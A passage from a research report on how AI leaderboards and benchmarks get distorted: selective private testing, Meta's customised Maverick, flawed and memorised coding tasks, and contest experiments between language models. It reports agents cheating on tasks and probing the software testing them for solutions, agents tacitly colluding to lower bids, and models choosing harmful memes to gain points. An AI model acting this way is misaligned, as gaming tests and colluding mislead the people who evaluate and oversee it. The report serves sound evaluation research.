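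Arena and the researchers also disagreed about fairness. Arena said it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, by its own account two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. The researchers said Cohere had never submitted private variants before and did so only to measure the advantage.

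Arena has since changed some of its rules. On September 18, 2025, it began labeling a score "preliminary" if the developer had tested the model anonymously before release. The label stays until enough new votes come in. Its April 2026 policy also requires a model with an early score to be identical to the version the developer later releases. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version.

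Developers may still test several unreleased variants privately. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended publishing every score and limiting each developer to, for example, three variants at a time. Arena adopted neither proposal for unreleased models, although a developer can't withdraw a public model once testing begins. Private testing is common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted more than 300 tests of unreleased models alongside about 400 public ones.

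New votes correct a lucky score only gradually. If a variant gained 20 points by luck over 1,000 votes, and Arena kept those votes in the average, its score would still be about 7 points too high after 2,000 new votes. Even a temporary advantage can be valuable, because models near the frontier usually don't keep their share of revenue for long.

### The Llama 4 Maverick case

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that a version of it ranked second on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The version people could download was a different model that lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers voters had seen.

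In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Arena, then called LMArena, said that Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta did attribute the rating of 1,417 to an "experimental chat version" in its launch text, which Willison also quoted. But readers could easily miss those words, because Meta praised the performance and cost of the model it was releasing in the same sentence.

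The standard version ranked 32nd when Arena tested it, according to The Decoder (2025). The Decoder warned that many models' scores were very close, so the 30-place drop may overstate the difference in quality.

The case combines benchmark-specific training with selective reporting. Meta tuned one version to win votes, then used its score to promote another. The rule that the tested and released models must match addresses this problem. The "preliminary" label wouldn't have solved it, because new votes would still have measured the customized version instead of the released one.

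### Unequal access to Arena's data

Private testing also gives developers more of the questions people ask on Arena. When a company connects its own model to the site, it receives every question that the model gets. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

Arena also showed some companies' models much more often than others'. On their busiest days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of match-ups, compared with 3.3% for Reka's. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience.

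Arena stops sending questions to models it retires. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This affected 80% of closed models and nearly 90% of open ones. Retiring models can distort the rankings if visitors start asking different kinds of questions, because a retired model's rating still reflects the old ones. Arena now publishes a list of the models it has retired.

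To test whether Arena data help, the researchers trained three copies of a model with seven billion parameters, varying only how much of the training data came from Arena. The first score below is the win rate against Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
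| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate on ArenaHard without improving the MMLU score. Arena objected that an AI model had judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment doesn't show that human voters would respond the same way. The lack of improvement on MMLU also doesn't prove that the training was useless, because ArenaHard questions come from real users, and a model may answer them better without improving on multiple-choice exams.

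Some of the advantage may come from repeated questions, though. Of the questions that Cohere received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, so a company that has one month's questions already has some of the next month's.

### Coding benchmarks with flawed tests

A model can gain an advantage on a benchmark without its developers deliberately tuning it. In SWE-bench Verified, a model is given a description of a bug and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. The tasks come from public software projects, which AI companies also use as training data.

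OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 with help from software engineers who removed faulty tasks, and stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

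Most of the flawed tests checked for something the task description didn't mention. In one task, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. In another, the description covered one bug, but the tests checked fixes for three.

The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that a strong model had struggled with, but it amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If those were all impossible to solve from their descriptions, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best reported score had already reached 80.9%, which left little room to measure further progress.

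OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. It used one model to prompt three others, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about the tasks. Each reproduced details of an original fix or the exact wording of a task. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning mentioned an option that the tests required but the task description left out, along with the approximate software version that introduced it.

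These examples prove that the models had seen some tasks, but not how many points they gained from having seen them. OpenAI was also judging a benchmark on which its own models competed. Epoch AI, an independent research group, reached a similar view of the benchmark's quality, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review supervised by researchers identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers identified 249.

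The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks work properly, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing some of the broken ones. Some tests accept incomplete fixes, and models may also have memorized answers. Flawed tests can therefore make scores too high as well as too low.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish the results of its audits and its checks for leaked answers, along with a second score on its cleanest tasks. OpenAI published its conclusions about the two benchmarks but not its verdict on each task, so others can't easily recalculate the scores. Ganhotra also points to companies' private benchmarks. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal coding benchmark, compared with 68.5% for its predecessor, without describing the tasks or testing any other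 company's model.

### Launch tables with unequal test conditions

In early September 2026, four companies released models within a week of each other. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 67.4%. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, points out that these scores don't come from one controlled test, even though they look like a ranking.

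A coding model works through a harness, which is software that gives it instructions and tools, manages its memory and decides when to stop. A better harness can raise the score without any change to the model. In one case that Marie cites, researchers raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points this way. That is more than the gap between the highest and lowest of the four DeepSWE scores.

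Companies often test their own new model and copy rivals' scores from other sources. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* evaluation, for example, uses scores from rivals' announcements unless otherwise noted. Copying scores saves money and avoids the risk of testing a rival's model badly. But the company can spend weeks finding the best settings for its own model, while the copied score may come from an older harness or a lower setting.

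The same model can therefore have very different scores in different companies' tables, as Marie shows.

| Benchmark and model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Meta's table gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 a lower score than the other table on one benchmark and a much higher score on the other, so it doesn't consistently make rivals look worse. Both tables also put Opus 5 ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench. The discrepancies are evidence of different test conditions, but not of an attempt to mislead.

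Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, which covers an earlier model, states that Meta generally reported the higher of a rival's published score and the score from Meta's own test. This protects rivals if Meta's test goes badly, but choosing the higher of two noisy scores introduces a small selection bias in their favor.

### How few tasks or votes can change a ranking

Many benchmarks combine several tasks into one ranking, and the formula affects how easily a developer could win by training on the test. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model in first place. They did this for every model on two leaderboards and reported the median.

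BIG-Bench Hard has 24 tasks, and its leaderboard had 4,507 models. When the leaderboard used average scores, the median model's developer needed to train on 13 tasks. When it averaged the share of rivals a model beat on each task, the number rose to 22. On MMLU, with 22 models and 57 subjects, the number rose from 16 to 44.5.

Ranking models by the average share of rivals they beat, rather than by average score, limits how much one perfect score can make up for weak results elsewhere. Suppose the leader averages 70% on 24 tasks, another model scores 50% on every task, and training on a task raises its score there to 100%. Training on ten tasks would lift its average above 70%. But if the leader beats 95% of its rivals on the average task and the other model beats 50%, the other model would have to take first place on 22 tasks to catch up under the rival-based ranking.

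These numbers show what would be possible and aren't evidence that developers have done it. They also assume that training on one task leaves the others unchanged. The median includes many weak models, and a model near the top would usually need fewer tasks.

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) studied a similar weakness in vote-based leaderboards by simulating several kinds of manipulation on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. Manipulating less than 2% of the votes was enough to move many models up two or three places. Each kind of manipulation could raise some models by 15 to 20 places, and together they could raise a model by as many as 45.

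Models already near the top were harder to move in the rankings, partly because they had more votes. In this dataset, 2% of the votes is about 2,000, while on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026 it would have been about 185,000. But a new model has far fewer votes of its own, so it may be easier to move than this comparison suggests.

Fleisig and colleagues didn't show that anyone had manipulated the real leaderboard this way. Since September 2025, Arena has filtered out votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns. Simulations on past votes can't show how much manipulation that filter would stop.

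Votes can also be biased without dishonesty. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from comparisons it inserts into ordinary chats. It found that these voters favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been using. Arena now corrects the ratings for both biases.

### A crowded top and wider usage

These problems matter more when the leading models have similar ratings. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) covers Arena ratings for 422 models from March 2024 to September 2026. From July 2024 on, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader more than doubled.

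Top scores are also close on other benchmarks. ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 list OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. On the older ARC-AGI-1, all three score 98.5%.

Raman and colleagues compared developers across eight categories, such as coding, mathematics and creative writing, and found that developers improve most where they are furthest behind. If a developer trailed the best rival by ten more points in a category, its next release gained an average of 4.8 more points there. The pattern held for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to study.

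Part of this could be luck, since a model whose rating is low by chance will seem to be behind and then catch up. Raman and colleagues tested for this and concluded that noise alone didn't explain the pattern. They used a mathematical model to propose another explanation. If each improvement in a skill is harder than the last, developers that are behind can make progress with less effort than the leader.

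Some models still differ in their strengths, even as developers catch up with one another. Google's and Meta's models tend to be relatively strong in creative writing and relatively weak in coding and mathematics, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's belong to a different group. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer did either better in every quarter or worse in every quarter than its overall strength would predict. These differences grew at first but later shrank, so models may still become more alike.

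This only partly fits Donahue and Raghavan's prediction that rewarding win rates pushes strong developers toward similar models. In the model Raman and colleagues use, developers also maximize win rates, but they can remain different if each finds different skills easier to improve. The data can't show how much the leaderboard influenced developers' choices.

To see whether customers also spread out, Raman and colleagues used OpenRouter data from January 2025 to September 2026. They measured the effective number of models,

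1 / (sum of all squared market shares).

If three models have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the effective number of models is 2.6. It would be 3 if they had equal shares and 1 if one model had the whole market. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of models on OpenRouter rose 2.4-fold and the effective number of developers 2.7-fold.

The market on OpenRouter therefore became less winner-take-all, although the starting date may exaggerate the change. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took more than 80% of OpenRouter's revenue, according to the data from Zhang and colleagues described earlier. That share puts the market's effective number by revenue below 1.6, so almost any later change would have made the market look more open.

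Raman and colleagues measure usage in tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, while Zhang and colleagues measure revenue. A cheap model can process a lot of text and earn little, so usage can be spread across many models even when a few earn most of the money, as they do in Zhang and colleagues' data.

Customers still prefer strong models, but they don't all choose the leader. Models within 150 Arena points of first place handled 70% of the OpenRouter text that the researchers could match to Arena ratings, and weaker models handled the other 30%. A 150-point gap is wide, since the leader would win about 70% of its comparisons with a model that far behind.

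These data cover only one marketplace, where some customers let software choose a model for them. They are consistent with a market in which quality matters a great deal but second place still has substantial value. As the gaps between models' scores shrink, first place depends more often on chance, and overtaking a rival takes less benchmark-specific training. A company that values the publicity of ranking first could therefore have more reason to distort its results, even as customers spread their spending across models.

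### Which distortions a different reward would reduce

The table sorts the cases by cause and shows what would happen if a sponsor replaced a first-place prize with one of the other two rules.

| Cause | Examples | Proportional prize | Absolute scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | Small leads on SWE-bench Verified | Changes payments slightly | Changes payments slightly |
| Selective reporting | Private variants, choice of test conditions | Still profitable | Still profitable |
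| Benchmark-specific training | Customized Maverick, memorized coding tasks | Still profitable | Still profitable |
| Manipulation | False votes | Harming a rival gains little | Harming a rival gains nothing |

Luck would matter much less under proportional rewards or absolute scoring. In the example with ten equally good models, the luckiest one takes the whole prize of 100 under winner-take-all. Under a proportional prize, its score of 73 would earn about 10.4, compared with an equal share of 10. Under absolute scoring, good and bad luck would cancel out over many tests, provided each developer published all its results.

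A developer that tests 27 model variants and publishes only the best result is rewarded for the part of its score that came from luck, whatever the reward rule. Selective reporting is also possible when a company compares a new model only with its own previous one, because the company still chooses which results to publish.

Proportional or absolute rewards would also still reward benchmark-specific training, since a memorized answer counts as much as any other correct answer. They would mainly make each extra point less valuable to developers competing for first place. Audits and new questions address the problem more directly, as would giving every model the same training before the test.

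Arenas can't easily get the advantage that absolute scoring has when votes are manipulated, because Bradley-Terry ratings depend on which rivals a model meets and how good they are. To reward absolute performance, an arena would need to have voters grade each answer on its own or compare every model with the same fixed set of answers.

None of these cases isolates the reward rule as the cause, because no leaderboard switched from rewarding first place to rewarding performance proportionally while keeping its tests, models and voters the same. Arena changed how it tested and labeled models, but it doesn't decide what rewards a high rank brings. Competition for first place may have encouraged Meta to customize Maverick, but the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified came from how its creators built the tasks, and those tests would have rejected correct fixes even if nobody had ranked the results.

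## Experiments in which language models compete

Researchers could cheaply isolate the effect of a reward rule by having one language model compete at the same task many times, changing only the reward rule in its instructions. No published study appears to have done this with winner-take-all, proportional and absolute rewards. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviewed 15 studies that compare language models with people in strategic games and found none on lottery contests or all-pay auctions.

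Teo expects models to differ from people in such contests. Textbooks give the equilibria of well-known games, so a model trained on those textbooks may recall the equilibrium. In a lottery contest, such a model would spend about the equilibrium amount, while people usually spend more.

Some of the evidence in Teo's own review doesn't fit this prediction. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so neither cooperates in equilibrium. GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot games and people in 37%, so the model was further from the equilibrium than people were.

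It is also unclear whether a prize makes a model try harder. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested 23 models on eight tasks, with 20 runs for each combination. Promising money for each correct answer, which is a form of absolute scoring, had no effect on performance. A payment rule could still affect choices such as how much to bid, because a model needs the rule to work out which bid earns the most.

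### Bidding for a shared prize

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, came closest to testing a proportional-prize contest. Copies of Google's Gemini Pro bid for parts of a network's capacity. Each agent paid its bid and received a share of the capacity equal to its share of all bids. With two agents and a capacity worth 2 to each, an agent that bids x against a rival's y earns

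2 · x / (x + y) − x.

This is the formula for a proportional-prize contest with a prize of 2. In equilibrium, each agent bids 0.5 and earns 0.5.

Agents told to maximize only their current-round profit settled on equilibrium bids. Another set of instructions covered ten rounds and explained that everyone would earn more if they all bid less. It advised agents to signal cooperation with low bids and to punish rivals that bid high. In one game, the agents cut their bids to 0.1 and 0.2. The lower bidder received only a third of the capacity but earned 0.57, more than in equilibrium. If both had bid 0.1, each would have earned 0.9.

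An agent could earn even more in a single round by breaking this unspoken agreement. A bid of 0.35 against a bid of 0.1 earns about 1.2. The risk of retaliation makes this less attractive when more rounds follow. In a second game, agents chose how much to produce. They retaliated against a rival that raised its output, and they stopped cooperating near the end.

The payment formula was the same under both sets of instructions, so the lower bids came from the longer time horizon and the advice. The advice seems to have mattered, because agents given a longer horizon without advice changed their choices only slowly. However, Yao and colleagues show results from only three trials of the cooperative bidding game.

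This kind of cooperation would be a problem for a sponsor who wants effort. If both agents bid 0.1 instead of 0.5, their total effort falls from 1 to 0.2. People in contest experiments also agreed to spend very little when they could talk, but these agents coordinated without exchanging messages.

### Auctions with one winner

An ordinary auction has a single winner, like a winner-take-all contest, but the losers pay nothing. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested five models in several types of auction and compared them with people in earlier experiments.

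In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to you. People tend to bid more than that. Of the language models tested, only Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to do the same. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3-8B mostly bid below the item's value, while GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, bid almost exactly its value.

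Models did overpay when an item was worth the same to everyone but nobody knew how much. Suppose an item is worth 100 and five bidders estimate its value at 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, and each bids its estimate. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid of 120 and loses 20. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, 110, and loses 10. This is another form of the winner's curse, since the bidder with the most optimistic estimate wins. Bidders can avoid it by bidding well below their estimates. As with people, the curse was worse for all five models in first-price auctions than in second-price auctions.

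The rules of an auction can strongly affect when models bid. In a simulated online marketplace with a fixed closing time, models placed 63% of the deciding bids in the last scheduled period. When a late bid extended the auction, they placed only 7% in that period. This is good evidence that models respond to the rules of a competition, although the experiment changed the auction's timing and not how the prize was divided.

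The description of an auction can also affect bids when the payment rule stays the same. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku bid closer to an item's value when the instructions described a second-price auction as a price rising on a clock. Gemini 2.0 Flash's bids didn't get closer, but they were already close to the item's value.

These models are old, and GPT-5-mini's results suggest that newer reasoning models make fewer bidding mistakes. Such experiments are also cheap. Shah and colleagues ran more than 1,000 auctions with GPT-4o for under $400.

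### Taking risks in races and at poker

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had models play a simplified race to develop AI. In each round, two companies choose between safe development, which moves them forward by 1, and unsafe development, which moves them forward by 1.5 and earns more in that round. The race lasts nine rounds on average, but the players don't know when it will end.

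The company in front at the end wins a prize of 100, and a tie splits it. The winner may then suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is

maximum risk × share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe development.

The maximum risk is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

This prize makes even a tiny lead valuable. If both companies choose safe development in all nine rounds, each earns 59, which is half the prize plus 9 from the individual rounds. If one company instead chooses unsafe development once, it finishes half a step ahead and earns about 110. Even at the highest risk level, where it has a 10% chance of a setback, it can expect about 99.

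With a proportional prize, the company would do better to stay safe. The half-step lead would raise its part of the prize only from 50 to 51.4, and if it faced the same 10% chance of losing everything, its expected earnings would fall from 59 to about 56. Pham and colleagues didn't test a proportional prize, because all their races gave the prize to the leader.

The seven models tested showed no common strategy. Models that chose unsafe development about equally often could still respond differently to risk, to a rival's moves, and to being ahead or behind. The models' strategies were more extreme and less varied than those of people in an earlier experiment. In races with three to five companies, having more competitors didn't consistently lead to more unsafe choices.

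Some of the unsafe choices may have been mistakes. A model could recall the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate its expected earnings. Models sometimes acted differently when they were given the correct arithmetic or when the labels for the two actions were changed. An unsafe choice is therefore weak evidence that a model was responding to the prize.

Poker is another way to measure risk-taking. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play 30 sessions of 100 hands, first against copies of themselves and then against each other. Against its own copies, GPT-5.4 chose to play about 45% of hands, while the three most cautious models played about 18% to 23%. When the models played each other, four kept roughly the same style, GPT-5.4 became bolder and Gemini 3.1 Pro became more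 cautious.

GPT-5.4 won 31% of all hands at the mixed tables and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 8%, compared with an equal share of 17%. But Gemini won more chips per winning hand, an average of 163 compared with 130 for GPT-5.4, not counting losses on other hands. A prize for the most hands won would therefore encourage a different style of play than a prize for the most chips.

Rong and colleagues also gave one player fewer chips than the others. Most models then played more cautiously, although contest theory predicts that a player who is behind will gamble when there is only one prize. The experiment didn't compare playing for chips with playing for first place, so it doesn't test that prediction directly.

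### Harmful choices in a tournament

In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), models compete for points called karma by choosing internet memes and posting them to online communities. Some of the memes are harmful, such as those with slurs or false claims about a public figure. Sakib, Haque and colleagues ran a tournament in which ten models could see one another's karma.

Models that chose harmful memes less often generally finished higher. The top three, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose them in 22% to 23% of rounds. The bottom two, both from Google's Gemma 3 family, chose them in 88% and 92%.

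This result follows largely from how the researchers set the payoffs. A harmless meme with a base value of b earns 6b in the right community. A harmful one earns the same if it stays up, but it has a 30% chance of removal, which costs 4b. Its expected payoff is

0.7 × 6b − 0.3 × 4b = 3b.

Harmful memes had slightly higher base values on average, but the best harmful option had a lower expected payoff than the best harmless one in all 98 events. With a removal risk below about 9%, the harmful option would have had the higher expected payoff in a typical event, and the standings might have been different. The tournament therefore doesn't show that competition generally rewards good behavior. The models knew that harmful memes might be removed, but they didn't know the payoffs, so many may have overestimated what harmful memes would earn.

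Competition itself doesn't seem to have made the models choose harmful memes much more often. On average, they chose them in 46% of tournament rounds, compared with 43% of rounds played alone without pressure. The comparison is rough because the tournament also reduced the karma of agents that posted to the same community in the same round.

The study gives conflicting evidence on whether falling behind made models more harmful. Sakib and colleagues report that agents above and below the median position chose harmful memes equally often, about 37% of the time. But the top five agents in the final standings averaged 29%, and the bottom five averaged 63%.

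They also report that agents chose harmful memes in 63% of rounds that followed a removal, compared with 35% of other rounds, and conclude that removal doesn't deter harmful choices. However, models that choose harmful memes more often also have more of them removed, so these models account for a larger share of the rounds after a removal. The gap could exist even if every model ignored removals or became slightly more careful after them.

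### Public competitions between models

Rankings in public competitions can rest on little evidence. In Alpha Arena, a competition organized by the company Nof1, six models traded cryptocurrency for two weeks with identical prompts. Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto* reports that ChatGPT lost 63% of its money and finished last, while a Chinese model made a healthy profit.

A single two-week contest can't separate skill from luck. Suppose six traders have no skill, and their two-week returns are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 30%. On average, the best trader will gain 38% and the worst will lose 38%, so the final table could make the winner look skilled. The poker study's 30 sessions give a much firmer basis for comparing models, but they still don't clearly separate Claude Sonnet 4.6, which won 19.2% of hands, from Xiaomi's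 MiMo-V2.5-Pro, which won 18.7%.

If only first place brings publicity, ranking models by profit rewards those that are behind for making riskier trades, while a customer investing money would prefer steady returns. Trading profit could instead be used as an absolute score, but it would have to be measured over many separate periods to be informative.

Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, ran tournaments between models and more than 200 volunteers. Each entrant divided 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever made more trips to a state won it, and whoever won more states won the match. Every entry played every other entry once, and the organizers ranked them by matches won. People took all top ten places, even in a tournament with equal numbers of human and model entries.

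The best human entry in the first tournament made 13 to 21 trips to each of five states and only 3 to 5 trips to each of the other four. Against an opponent who made 11 trips to every state, it would win five states to four. This works because each match is winner-take-all, so losing a state badly is no worse than losing it narrowly, and winning a fifth state wins the match. If each state were instead worth one point, the same entry would earn only five of the nine points.

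Dagaev and colleagues describe the models' entries as simpler and more stereotyped than the human ones. Human entries closed in November 2025, so current models might do better. The models also had to submit fixed strategies, so the experiment didn't test whether they could learn from earlier matches.

### Cheating without a rival

Models also cheat when they have no rival, so when a model cheats in a competition, the competition may not be the cause. In *CHEATBENCH*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI agents tasks that called for honest work but offered opportunities to cheat. The researchers counted both failed and successful attempts to cheat, but didn't penalize an agent for merely noticing an opportunity.

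Overall rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. The table shows results for five of the ten categories, with averages across all nine agents.

| Task | Competition? | Average cheating rate | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical research | No | 83% | 62% | 90% |
| Routine calculations | No | 81% | 10% | 100% |
| Software engineering | No | 22% | 0% | 0% |
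| Drawing contest | Yes | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| Board games | Yes | 43% | 0% | 25% |

Both the highest and the lowest averages in the table come from tasks without a rival. The tasks also differed in difficulty and in how easily an agent could cheat, so these averages don't show that competition reduces cheating. To measure the effect of a rival, researchers would need to give agents the same task with and without one.

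Phan and colleagues also cite a 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. It found that agents had probed the software testing them to see whether it would reveal the solution. Agents can therefore cheat to get a better test score even when nobody is competing for first place.

The software around a model, called its harness, can also affect how often it cheats. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42% of cases with Meta's own harness and in 97% with a general-purpose one, averaged over nine categories. If each company in a public competition uses its own harness, one model could therefore look more honest than another for reasons unrelated to the reward.

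### Separating the rule from the wording

A model usually learns the reward rule from its instructions, so researchers who change the rule can easily change the tone too. For example, "only first place wins" describes a reward rule, while "beat the others at all costs" tells the model how to behave. If an experiment adds both sentences, researchers can't tell which one changed the model's choices.

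Sakib and colleagues separated these effects in a version of their game without rivals. They gave three models the same 33 events and varied the instructions. The table shows how each change affected the percentage of harmful choices.

| Change to the instructions | Change in harmful choices (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize karma aggressively | −2.0 | −12.2 to +8.2 |
| Threatening language | −3.0 | −10.1 to +3.0 |
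| Higher target, no elimination | −1.0 | −10.2 to +8.2 |
| Elimination for missing the target, in calm language | +9.2 | +1.0 to +17.3 |
| Aggressive language added to the elimination rule | +2.0 | −7.1 to +11.1 |

Only the elimination rule had a clear effect, and the interval for that effect barely excludes zero. Elimination also had the largest effect in an earlier test with the same three models, but the estimate there was about twice as large, so the true size of the effect is uncertain.

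The elimination rule depended on an agent's own karma, not its rank, so it was absolute scoring with a threshold, like ARC Prize's bonus for reaching 85%. A steep reward can therefore create pressure even without rivals. Self-preservation may not explain the models' choice of harmful memes either, because they recommended them 9 points more often when advising a client than they chose them when playing for themselves.

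In other experiments, wording had a much larger effect. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the CheatBench instructions, with the same tasks and rewards for success, cut GPT-6 Astra's overall score from 47% to 3% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 46% to 13%. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score fell less, from 75% to 59%.

Phan and colleagues also changed one sentence in an existing chess test. In the original, agents read that the test would measure their ability to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". The new version referred instead to their chess ability "with other players". GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to 0%, with 20 games for each combination of model and wording.

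Both versions describe a competition, so having an opponent can't explain the difference. Phan and colleagues point out that no agent can beat the best chess programs through its own play. An instruction to beat everyone else may encourage cheating mainly when honest success looks impossible. Absolute scoring could have the same effect if the target is too high.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that the effect of describing an agent as cooperative or selfish depended on the size of the payoffs and sometimes reversed. Differences in how individual models responded to the language of the prompt explained 17% of the variation in results, more than the size of the payoffs did on its own.

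An experiment on reward rules would need to describe each rule in several ways, preferably in several languages. It would also need many runs. The MemeEconomy comparison used about 100 choices per condition, so its estimate of the effect of elimination had a margin of error of about 8 points. Halving that margin would take about 400 choices per condition.

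## How grading and training rules change what a model learns

A reward in training affects every later conversation with the model, unlike a reward described only in a finished model's instructions. Benchmark scores can have a similar influence because developers use them to choose between versions of a model and sometimes train on the same kinds of questions.

### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

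Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response, so a guess never scores worse than "I don't know." If a model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that grading answers only as right or wrong is one reason language models hallucinate, or produce plausible but false statements. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed graded this way, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

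They propose subtracting points for wrong answers. The evaluator chooses a confidence level t and tells the model to answer only if its confidence is higher. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs

t / (1 − t).

If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average, while one with a 60% chance earns 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but by its own formula a penalty of 2 would set the threshold at 67%.

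Penalizing wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose two models both answer the same 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, one responds "I don't know" and the other guesses, getting 8 right and 32 wrong. Right-or-wrong grading, which gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, puts the model that guesses ahead by 68 to 60. If each wrong answer instead loses 3 points, that model scores −28 and the other still scores 60.

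Right-or-wrong grading is a form of absolute scoring, so it rewards guessing even when a model has no rivals. Ranking models by accuracy adds a competitive reason to guess.

Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the penalty for wrong answers, because a model that guesses the right amount under a light penalty will guess too often under a heavy one. If each question states its confidence threshold, a single model could do best at every threshold. They also want well-known benchmarks such as SWE-bench to include penalties, since a few specialized tests can't outweigh the many that reward guessing. In a later article, Kalai and co-authors call tests that state their penalties "open rubric" evaluations.

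### How rankings change when errors cost points

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to t = 0.5. Only three of the 36 models tested gave more correct answers than wrong ones, so a model that answered "I don't know" to every question would score zero and rank fourth.

*KGHaluBench* (2026) shows that models with the same accuracy can hallucinate at very different rates. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both passed its basic accuracy check on 38.8% of questions, but Llama declined to answer more often and hallucinated on 30.0%, compared with 58.7% for Gemma. Subtracting one point per error would give Llama a score of about 9 and Gemma about −20.

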